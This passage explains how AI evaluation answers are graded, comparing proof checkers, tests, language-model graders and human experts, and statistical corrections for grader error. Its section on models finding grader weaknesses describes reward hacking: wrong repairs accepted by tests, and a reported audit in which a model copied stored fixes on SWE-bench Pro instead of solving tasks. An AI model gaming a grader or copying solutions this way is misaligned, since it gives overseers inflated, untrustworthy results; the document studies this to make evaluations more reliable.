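A formal proof checker could grade Omni-MATH's proof problems if the model wrote its proofs in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer verify them. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Checking usually takes seconds or minutes and doesn't require anyone to understand the proof. Because the kernel is small and many people have examined it, the acceptance of an invalid proof is much less likely than any of the errors described so far.

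The kernel cannot check whether the problem was translated correctly into a formal statement. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing any number by zero gives 0, so a careless translation can make a hard problem easy or impossible to solve. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them and every model can pass. The grader must also reject proofs that add axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

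A false fail can occur when a model finds a valid argument but cannot express it formally. This is an error if the battery is meant to measure mathematical insight, because the score then partly reflects skill in Lean, but not if the battery is meant to measure formal proof writing. The method has no single error rate, because nearly all the risk comes from the translations into the formal language, and their quality varies between batteries. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to read each translation, and this takes the most work.

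The same technique can show that a program meets a specification. But the team would need a precise formal description of what each of the 40 programs in the example battery should do. Writing these descriptions would probably take far more work than writing tests, and leaving partial refunds out of a description would be no better than leaving them out of a test.

### Using a language model as the grader

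A language model can grade answers that have no fixed form. The evaluator gives the model the task, the answer and a standard such as a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

The choice of grading model can change the result. Ballon and colleagues removed unsuitable problems from Omni-MATH and had five models answer the remaining 4,181. They graded every answer with both Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original grader, and the newer GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini did the grading. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another almost four points higher. An evaluator who uses only one grader therefore can't assume that its errors affect all models equally.

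Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed, to find out which grader was right. After they set aside cases caused by dataset errors, such as wrong reference answers, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases. Usually it had misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. In one problem, the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal for every n, but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it looked different.

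The 96.4% is a share of disagreements, and the graders disagreed on only about 8% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of the answers, plus any on which both graders made the same mistake. Yet the graders gave GPT-5 almost the same overall score, so Omni-Judge's false passes and false fails must have nearly cancelled out. A total can therefore be about right even when the grader has made a few hundred mistakes, but it is little help to someone studying the model's individual failures.

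Long pieces of work usually need a rubric. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics, written with the papers' authors, divide the work into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in less than 15 minutes. A model passes or fails each requirement, and the score is a weighted average. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, while the model does it for about $66. But each rubric took several weeks to write.

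Starace and colleagues compared the verdicts of several grading models with those of human experts. They used F1, a measure that falls when a grader accepts wrong work or rejects right work. Their chosen grader, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. GPT-4o cost more, at $120 per paper, but scored 0.73. A grader based on o1 disagreed with the experts on 16% of requirements. Many of these errors cancel out in a score that averages hundreds of requirements, unless the grader is consistently too lenient or too strict. The grader may wrongly fail some work because it reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant and can miss working code elsewhere.

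Some work is hard to divide into requirements. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts judged whether a model's work or a person's was better. Each comparison took them over an hour, so the team also trained a grading model to do it. The grading model agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so the grading model comes close to human agreement partly because human agreement is low.

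The GDPval grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. An evaluator who validates a grader on older models may therefore overestimate how well it will judge newer ones. The grader also had no internet access and could run only Python, and the team marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

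Clearer questions produce much better agreement. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for agents that work with several kinds of media, uses GDPval's measure of agreement but applies it to separate pass/fail criteria. Its grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, and the raters agreed with one another on 99.8%. Because the grader and the raters each passed about 70% of the criteria by weight, chance would produce 57.6% agreement. The grader scored 38.6 points above chance out of a possible 42.4, which gives a kappa of 0.91. *MKA* is a year newer than GDPval, so better models probably explain some of the improvement. But agreement between human raters also rose, from 70.8% to 99.8%, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the questions. People disagree far more often about which of two reports is better than about whether a report contains a particular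 figure.

Experts can also appear to agree closely with a model's grading because of how researchers ask them about it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts who had first graded answers on their own judged 96% of the model's grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. But their own scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the model's, and the model was 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. The model's score was within ten points of the expert's in 40% of cases, and two experts' scores were that close only slightly more often, in 46.7%. An expert who calls a grade acceptable may still have given a different one, so independent grading is the stricter check.

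### Asking human experts

All the agreement figures for model graders are based on the assumption that people are a good standard, but how good they are depends on the question. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people graded students' answers about computer commands almost identically. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders give the same scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common, was 0.949. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law had a correlation of only 0.367, and all three agreed on just three of the 20 statements they graded.

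Averaging helps when graders disagree for unrelated reasons, because a strict grader and a lenient one partly balance each other. In *SteuerLLM*, a language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the experts' average across 59 statements. But a correlation shows only that two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it would be the same if the model had added ten points to every score. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare the model's average score with the experts'. And if all the experts share a mistaken view of the law, scores that follow their average will reflect the same mistake.

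Human graders can be too strict. Maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human repairs that their projects had once accepted, but on average they rated the human repairs as 90% of the way to acceptance. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. A yes-or-no grade turns a small difference in taste into a complete failure, so a finer scale or a list of separate criteria would lose less information. Knowing whose work they are grading can also bias people. GDPval's experts worked without labels, but they could still have recognized some models, because OpenAI's often used dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

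Cost usually decides how a team checks answers. At 15 minutes a repair and $100 an hour, having an engineer grade all 200 repairs in the example battery would cost $5,000 per model, over six times the cost of the runs. Having two engineers grade everything, to measure their agreement, would cost $10,000. A more realistic plan is to grade all 200 with tests and have engineers read a random sample of both passes and failures. Reading 20 of each would cost $1,000. Even if all 20 sampled passes were right, though, as many as 14% of all passes could be false.

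### How the graders compare

The measurements in this table come from different tasks and use different denominators, so they are more useful for seeing how each grader can fail than for ranking the graders.

| Grader | Cost | Measured error | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Almost nothing | Up to 5.2% overstatement on WebArena (Zhu and colleagues) | False fails with whole strings, false passes with partial ones |
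| Program tests | Low to run, higher to write well | Too weak in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks (Yu and colleagues); 31 points on KernelBench | False passes, but false fails if the tests demand one particular solution |
| Final state | Low to run, higher to design | 32.5 points on an early CVE-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) | False passes, or false fails if a valid result is missing |
| Formal proof | Low to run, high to translate the problems | Depends on the translations | False passes if the statement is too easy, false fails if it is impossible |
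| Language model | Varies with length and grading model; about $66 for a PaperBench attempt with o3-mini | 3.8% disagreement with people on clear criteria (*MKA*), 34% on overall preference (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Varies by model; 6.4 points too lenient on business questions |
| Human experts | From minutes to tens of hours of skilled work | 0.2% disagreement with one another on clear criteria, 29% on overall preference | Varies by person |

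A battery can combine graders. The example team could use tests to decide whether a repair works and a language model with a short rubric to judge whether it is readable. The team should report the two results separately, because readers couldn't tell from a single number which grader caused a surprising score. The frequency and direction of a grader's errors affect how a team can correct a score for known errors and what happens when a model learns to exploit the grader.

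### What an outsider needs to recheck a grade

Yu and colleagues could audit SWE-bench because its leaderboard kept the repairs that agents had submitted. They had to leave out the few agents whose developers had not provided any. METR's study likewise relied on repairs from runs by another research group, Epoch AI. If the leaderboard and Epoch AI had stored only scores, nobody could have checked the original passes.

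The evaluator should therefore publish the model's work, whether that is an answer, a program or a copy of the final state. The task logs show how the model produced it. For automatic grading, an outsider also needs the exact tests or reference answers and the code that applies them. In SWE-bench, for example, rereading the tests alone would not have revealed the log reader's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that the builders of 80% of the benchmarks they assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in design or implementation, so outsiders cannot rely on builders to disclose them.

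A model grader needs more documentation, because the same rubric can produce different grades with another model or prompt. Ballon and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as a combination of dataset, tested model and grader. That means publishing the rubric, the grading prompt and the exact model version and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the grader's logs. These become especially important if the provider withdraws the grading model, because outsiders can then no longer repeat the grading but can still read the verdicts and any reasons the model gave. GDPval offers its grader as an online service, so others can use it but can't examine the model behind it.

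Evaluators should also publish how well the grader agrees with people, corrected for chance. If 95% of attempts at a hard battery fail, a grader that rejects everything agrees with a perfect one 95% of the time, but its kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, is zero. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this doesn't show how common the omission is in the field. Caban recommends a minimum of 0.67 on another such statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for exploratory work, and 0.80 if the score is used to decide whether a system can be deployed. He takes the lower threshold from Krippendorff's work and proposes the higher one himself. Evaluators still need separate counts of false passes and false fails, because a single agreement figure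 doesn't show which way the grader errs.

Publishing all this conflicts with keeping tasks private. Starace and colleagues hid the rubric from agents during the attempt so that the agents could not tailor their work to its criteria, but once a rubric is public, a later model may have trained on it. If the example team published the repairs, tests and logs for only the four programs it releases, anyone could check about 12 passes among those programs' 20 tasks.

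An evaluator who uses human graders should publish the grading instructions and each grader's verdict and reasons. From the majority verdict alone, a reader can't tell whether the graders were unanimous or split two to one. METR's maintainers recorded why they rejected a repair, how confident they were and how close it came to being acceptable. These records let METR distinguish broken code from untidy code.

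## When is a fallible method good enough?

Any grader can make mistakes, and paying experts to check every verdict usually costs too much. Software testers have faced this difficulty for decades and call it the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of a program. As *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle is easy to build for a function that checks for leap years, because testers know the right answers. For most programs they don't, and working them out by hand is laborious. In the extreme case, people write the program to find an answer nobody knows.

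Barr and colleagues call an oracle, such as a grader, sound if everything it accepts is correct, meaning it gives no false passes. They call it complete if it accepts everything that is correct, meaning it gives no false fails. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a grader can be sound by rejecting every attempt or complete by accepting every attempt. Barr and colleagues say an oracle generally cannot be both.

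Testers therefore rely on partial checks. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a program that multiplies 1.465732 by 2.74312 and returns 7,000,000. A tester can reject that result without knowing the right one. Another check compares two runs of the same program. If a program calculates eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either correct value. Testers call this a metamorphic relation. They can also have a second team write the same program independently, then investigate every input on which the two versions disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have made the same mistake.

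The example team could check the invoicing task without a reference invoice. Listing the items in a different order should not change the total, and an order followed by a full refund should come to zero. But a faulty repair that returned zero for every invoice would pass both checks.

A heuristic is a rule that is useful but sometimes wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* argues that all oracles are heuristics, because no tester can specify everything that a program should and shouldn't do. For example, a program that takes ten hours to answer 4 when asked for 2 + 2 passes an exact-match check but clearly has a fault.

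### A check with a known chance of error

Some fallible checks have an error limit that can be calculated. Suppose a task gives a model two tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and asks for their product. The model submits C. The grader could multiply A by B and compare the result with C, but if each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications.

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that needs much less computation. The grader picks a random column of 1,000 zeros and ones, called r. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result to get A(Br). It also calculates Cr. If the arithmetic is exact, a correct C always makes the two results match, so a mismatch means C is wrong. Each round takes three million multiplications, so ten rounds take 3% of the work of the full calculation.

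A wrong C can pass a round by luck. Suppose the right product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the model submits (5, 6) and (7, 9). The mistake affects the comparison only if the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time.

Larger or more numerous mistakes cannot raise the chance of passing a round above 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference between AB and C has a nonzero entry in some column j. Switching the jth entry of any r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can't match both before and after the switch. This switch groups all the possible choices of r into pairs, and a wrong C passes with at most one member of each pair. Its chance of passing is therefore at most 1/2 for one round and (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, for ten independent rounds.

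This figure limits the share of wrong products that pass. The share of passing products that are wrong also depends on how often the model multiplies correctly. If it never did, very few of its products would pass, but all of those would be wrong.

The limit on the chance of error holds even for a wrong answer designed to fool the grader, as long as the grader picks r after the model has submitted C. The limit depends only on the grader's own random choices, so it requires no assumptions about the answers. Language models used as graders have no such limit. Asking one for its verdict ten times doesn't reduce the chance of error to 1/1024, because whatever made it misjudge an answer once will probably make it misjudge that answer again.

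### What a guarantee leaves out

A proof checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the intended task. Suppose a team's specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly confirm that it does. The team forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

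Barr and colleagues describe further problems with formal specifications. A specification is simpler than the program it describes, so it may allow behaviour that is impossible in practice. Someone also has to decide whether the program's actual output matches the abstract result in the specification. Freivalds' test has a similar gap, since it can't show that A and B were the right matrices for the problem.

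A guaranteed checker therefore doesn't always make a battery more accurate. If the translators got 5% of the formal statements wrong, up to 5% of the results could be misleading even if the checker made no mistakes. A fallible grader that misjudged 2% of the answers to the original problems might do better. But once an expert corrects a bad translation, it stays fixed for every future model, whereas a fallible grader can make new mistakes on each new answer.

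### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

If a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the score. Let p be the share of attempts that are really right. The grader accepts right attempts with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. Right attempts then contribute ps to the observed pass rate, q, and wrong attempts contribute (1 − p)f:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

The right-hand side equals f + p(s − f), so

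p = (q − f) / (s − f)

To estimate s and f for the example battery, engineers grade repairs by hand until they have 100 right ones and 100 wrong ones. The tests accept 92 of the right repairs and 6 of the wrong ones, so s is 0.92 and f is 0.06. The observed pass rate is 0.60, which gives

p = (0.60 − 0.06) / (0.92 − 0.06) ≈ 0.63

About 126 of the model's 200 repairs (63%) were therefore right. The tests rejected about ten of these and accepted four or five wrong ones. The 63% estimate is uncertain, partly because s and f each come from only 100 repairs.

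Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as graders, and shows that uncorrected scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The errors balance when p equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 0.43 for the example battery. A model that really repaired 20% of the programs would score about 23%, and one that repaired 80% would score about 75%. The gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 52, but their order would not change. A firm that only wants to know which model is better can therefore skip the correction, as long as s and f are the same for both.

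The correction works badly if the grader is weak. With s at 0.60 and f at 0.40, each point of random error in the pass rate becomes five points of error in the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability.

It also requires enough examples of both right and wrong answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three hand-labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Lee and colleagues give a rule for how many right and wrong answers to check by hand. For the example battery, the rule would give about 127 right repairs and 73 wrong ones, which would make the result slightly more precise than checking 100 of each.

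Finally, s and f must hold for the answers that the team wants to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. But their hand-checked examples included no pairs in which both comments came from people, so they had to assume that the rates were the same for those pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

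Grading 200 repairs by hand to estimate s and f costs as much as grading all of one model's attempts directly, and the team may have to grade more than 200 to find 100 wrong ones, so the correction isn't worth the money for a single model. It saves money if the team can use the same s and f for many models, since grading ten models entirely by hand would cost $50,000. But the same s and f may not hold for every model, because a grader may treat some models' work differently from others', as GDPval's did.

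### Grading everything cheaply and a sample carefully

In two-stage grading, a cheap grader marks every attempt and experts mark a random sample of them, so the team doesn't have to rely on error rates from other models. Suppose engineers read 20 of the example model's 120 passed attempts and 20 of its 80 failed ones, and find that 19 of the passed attempts and 3 of the failed ones were correct. The team would then estimate that 114 of all the passed attempts and 12 of all the failed ones were correct, for a total of 126 out of 200, or 63%.

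The sample has to be random. Engineers who read only suspicious attempts will find more mistakes per hour, but they can't use those attempts to estimate how many mistakes remain among the others.

Prediction-powered inference combines many verdicts from a fallible grader with a few reliable ones. It starts with the fallible grader's pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which that grader overstated success in a sample that experts also graded. Suppose engineers read 40 repairs drawn at random from all 200. The tests passed 24 of these and the engineers passed 25, so the tests understated success by 1/40, or 2.5 points. Adding this to the tests' 60% pass rate on all 200 repairs gives an estimate of 62.5%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators consider this technique when using a language model as a grader.

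The engineers' verdicts alone also give 62.5%, since 25 of 40 repairs were right. The reason to use the tests as well is to get a more precise estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for comparing the methods. The table applies these formulas to the example battery, using the same s and f as before and treating the tasks as independent.

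| Method | Cost of experts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts grade 40 repairs, tests ignored | $1,000 | 7.6 points |
| Correction formula, with s and f estimated from the same 40 | $1,000 | 6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | $1,000 | 5.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | $1,000 | 5.0 points |
| Experts grade all 200 repairs | $5,000 | 3.4 points |

The tuned version gives the tests less weight when they are worse at predicting the experts' verdicts. In this example the best weight is about two-thirds. To reach the same precision without the tests, engineers would need to read about 94 repairs instead of 40. The formulas are approximate for such a small sample, but the methods should usually rank in the same order. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula when the grader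 is imperfect and the experts' sample is random.

A cheap grader can also make an estimate worse. If about half the attempts are correct and false passes are as common as false fails, the untuned method gives a worse estimate than expert grading alone once the grader disagrees with the experts on more than a quarter of verdicts. GDPval's grader disagreed with experts on 34%. The tuned version largely avoids this problem because it can give a poor grader almost no weight.

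The correction formula needs an even better grader. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same number of expert verdicts to grade the model directly, assuming that the cheap grader could mark an unlimited number of attempts. If a grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time for the formula to be more precise than direct expert grading. At 85%, the formula helps only when the model's true score is near 50%, and at 90%, it helps for scores between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven language models they tested as graders was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as easier to judge.

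Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the hand-graded answers come from a model with a different success rate. Suppose the team had studied its tests on an older model that repaired 30% of the programs, and the tests had given that model 31.8%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the extra 1.8 points from the new model's raw score of 60%, and the result, 58.2%, would be further from the truth than the raw score. The correction formula would give the right answer for both models, as long as s and f stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when experts can grade a new sample for each model, but a team that has to reuse old hand-graded answers should use the correction formula.

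### Can the model use heuristics too?

A model can also reach a right answer by a method that doesn't always work. This possibility was part of a debate about FrontierMath, a mathematics battery from Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) describes the battery as hundreds of original problems that take specialists hours or days and have exact answers, such as whole numbers, that a program can check. The problems are meant to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who hasn't done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. On 300 such problems, guessing would get fewer than three right on average.

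A rule against guessing doesn't exclude reasoning that the model hasn't proved. Asked for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers, a model might notice that the shorter sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, assume that the squares continue, and answer 1,000,000. That answer is right, and nobody would find it by picking a number at random. But the same approach can fail. If you place points on a circle and connect every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A model that assumed the doubling continues would answer 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31.

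In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of FrontierMath problems when it could use Python. Some mathematicians had expected a model with that score to do very well on olympiad problems, which require proofs. But o3-mini did much worse when people tried it on proof problems from school competitions. Critics suspected that problems with numerical answers tend to reward calculation and familiar patterns more than the ideas a proof requires.

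The mismatch had other possible causes. OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, so the people who tried it may not have seen its full ability. The problems also varied in how easy their answers were to guess. o3-mini is now long out of date, so the episode doesn't show what current systems can prove.

Supporters of numerical answers can reply that a program can check them cheaply and without subjective judgement, and that finding a pattern before anyone has proved it is a real mathematical skill. Both sides can be right because they are defending different claims. A correct number is evidence that a model can find answers to problems of this kind, which may be all an engineer needs, but it is weaker evidence that the model can show why the answer is right. Designers who claim that their battery measures proof have to require proofs and pay for formal translations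 or expert graders.

An easier compromise is to ask for the answer in several cases, including one where the obvious pattern breaks. That would catch some shortcuts, but a model could still pass without a proof. The example battery allows heuristics for a similar reason. If a model tries changes until the invoicing program works, the firm has a working program, even if the model doesn't understand why the change worked. But trial and error might succeed on small programs and fail on large ones, which would make the score a poor guide to other work.

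### When a model finds the grader's weaknesses

Error rates measured on ordinary answers can become useless once a capable model finds a weakness in the grader. Suppose a new model also passes 60% of the example battery, but has found a way to get half of its wrong repairs accepted. The real value of f is then 0.50, and the share of right repairs is (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.92 − 0.50), or 24%. A team that still used 0.06 would report 63%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer who uses a grader in training rewards every answer it accepts, including the wrong ones.

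A model can also get credit for work it didn't do. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, published an audit of runs on SWE-bench Pro, a battery of software tasks. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a software vendor's account of the audit, reports that in 63% of the successful runs by Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the stored solutions, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, although that model's score also fell.

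The score fell less than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking access to the solutions lowered it by only 14. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. So the original score overstated its ability by about 14 points, assuming the restrictions didn't also block legitimate help.

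The test results in these runs may have been correct, because a copied fix can work perfectly. An engineer who read only the final fix would also have accepted it. Neither the correction formula nor an expert sample would reveal the copying unless the experts also checked how the model reached its answer.

Blocking one route to the solutions may leave others open. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar restrictions, but says that they may be incomplete and that the standard copies of the battery may still lack them. Two evaluators could therefore report different scores for the same model because only one had blocked access to the solutions.

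Having experts review a new sample of passes offers better protection than relying on old error rates, because the sample includes whatever the current model is doing. A small sample will probably reveal a common exploit but can easily miss a rare one. If a quarter of the passes depended on an exploit that engineers could recognise, the chance of finding no such pass in a random sample of 20 would be only 0.3%. If 2% did, the chance would be 67%.

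To search more widely, the International Network suggests using language models to scan the logs for cheating and checking the scanners against human labels. The human check is essential, because a scanner that finds nothing may be missing everything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check on agents that handle transactions flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula couldn't help, because it gives an estimate of zero or less whenever the observed rate is zero.

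Graders can also make exploits harder by choosing part of the test after the model has finished, as Freivalds' test does. The example team could generate new invoices after the model submits its repair, so the model couldn't tailor the repair to them. This wouldn't give a guarantee like Freivalds', because a wrong repair might fail on only one invoice in a million, whereas a wrong matrix product fails for at least half of the random columns.

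### When a heuristic is acceptable

A team can rely on a fallible grader if it has measured the grader's errors on answers like the ones it is now grading. For a new model, this normally requires experts to read a new random sample of answers and their logs. If the team can't do this, it can reuse older error rates for a model that behaves like the earlier ones, but it should state that it assumes those rates still apply. Reusing them is riskier if developers trained the model on the same grader, because it has had more opportunity to learn the grader's weaknesses.

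The remaining error must also be small enough for the decision. Suppose the firm's two candidate models score 60% and 80% on the example battery. The tests are probably good enough to choose between them, if a sample of each model's work shows no sign that the tests favour one. They are not good enough to show that the lower-scoring model is below a safety threshold of 65%. Correcting for the tests' known errors raises its score to 63%, and a slightly higher rate of false fails would raise it past the threshold. For the safety decision, it is worth paying engineers $5,000 to grade all 200 repairs, which would remove most of the doubt about the grader but not about whether 200 tasks are enough.

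If nobody has measured the grader's errors, the team should report the score as the share of attempts the grader accepted, not the share that were correct.

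## What does a failed task show?

The model in the example battery failed 80 of its 200 tasks. All 80 failures count the same in the score, but they can have different causes. Suppose the team reads all 80 logs and finds that in 12 runs, a bug in the scaffold cut off the end of the instruction, which described the fault. In another 20, the model was still working when its $4 budget ran out. In the other 48, it submitted a repair and the tests rejected it, though some of those repairs were correct.

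A pass is easier to interpret than a failure. If the grader was right and the model did the work itself, a pass shows that the model can do the task under the tested conditions, though not that it would succeed every time or on a similar task in a real company. A failure doesn't show that the model can't do the task, because that claim covers every prompt, tool and budget anyone might try, and an evaluator tries only a few. Elicitation is a search through these combinations, and the evaluator can't know when they have found the best one.

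A model can also fail a task before it reaches the part that tests the skill being measured. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network for testing attacks on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). The model got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

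### Which failures should an evaluator fix?

Much current practice comes from guidelines that METR published in 2024. They are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after moderate further elicitation, without doing all of that work. The evaluator trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, gives it the best available scaffold, and then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

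Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on almost any task. The 12 runs with a truncated instruction are an example. METR also includes ethical refusals, which a little extra training can usually remove, and cases where an agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. Evaluators should correct for these failures even in the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

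The choice between rerunning the tasks and counting them as successes can affect a decision. If the example team reran the 12 tasks for $48 and the model passed nine, its score would rise to 64.5%, just below the 65% safety threshold. Counting all 12 as successes would raise the score to 66%, above the threshold. Rerunning gives better evidence whenever the team still has access to the model.

Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept or lose track of something it read earlier. Evaluators should try to reduce such failures on a separate set of development tasks, but any that remain in the final test count against the model.

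Trade-offs are failures that are easy to fix, but the fix could cause harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less could lead to mistakes on other tasks. METR lets evaluators correct these failures in the final test, as they would spurious ones. Alternatively, evaluators can work on at least the five most important types of failure during development and count any failures that remain.

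To judge whether a failure of behaviour is spurious or real, METR asks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the model mostly errs in the same direction. A model that always gives up too early may only need a reminder of its remaining budget, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many steps an approach will take probably lacks a skill.

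METR had not tested whether failures fall into these groups and called its recommendations "reasoned guesses". It also warned that the method overestimates ability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. Evaluators who look for bugs only in failed runs will almost always raise the score. That bias is reasonable for a safety decision, where a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, but a firm comparing two models needs evaluators to read both models' failures equally carefully.

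The firm might also classify some failures differently. An official who worries that someone will retrain the model to comply would count a refusal as a spurious failure. A firm that will use the model as sold might count it as a real one, because the bug stays unfixed whether the model refuses or lacks the skill.

### Tuning without inflating the score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests dividing tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators first use two to five exploratory tasks to try things by hand and see how the model behaves. They then use 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score, and they don't look at those until tuning is over. They should also record every setting they try, including any they discard.

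The example team should keep each program's five tasks together, as it should when it publishes a sample. It could use one program for exploration, 29 for tuning and 10 for evaluation, which gives sets of 5, 145 and 50 tasks.

The network calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Such tuning inflates the score even if it doesn't improve the model's performance. Suppose the team tries ten prompts on all 200 tasks, and each prompt gives the model a 60% chance on every task. The scores will still differ by luck, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of ten such scores averages about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the team would report roughly 65%. The winning prompt would still average 60% on new tasks. The inflation is worse if the team also adds hints that help only with the tasks it has seen, such as a reminder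 to check for partial refunds.

To avoid basing the final score on only 50 tasks, the team could write five extra programs for $5,000, tune the prompt on their 25 tasks and keep all 200 for the final score. With so few tuning tasks, the team would sometimes pick a worse prompt, but the final score would be an unbiased measure of the chosen prompt.

### How much the scaffold matters

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These figures predate a major upgrade that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page dates to February 2026, so the gaps may differ with current scaffolds.

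A more specialised scaffold doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It measured time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Neither product appeared to beat the default scaffolds, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

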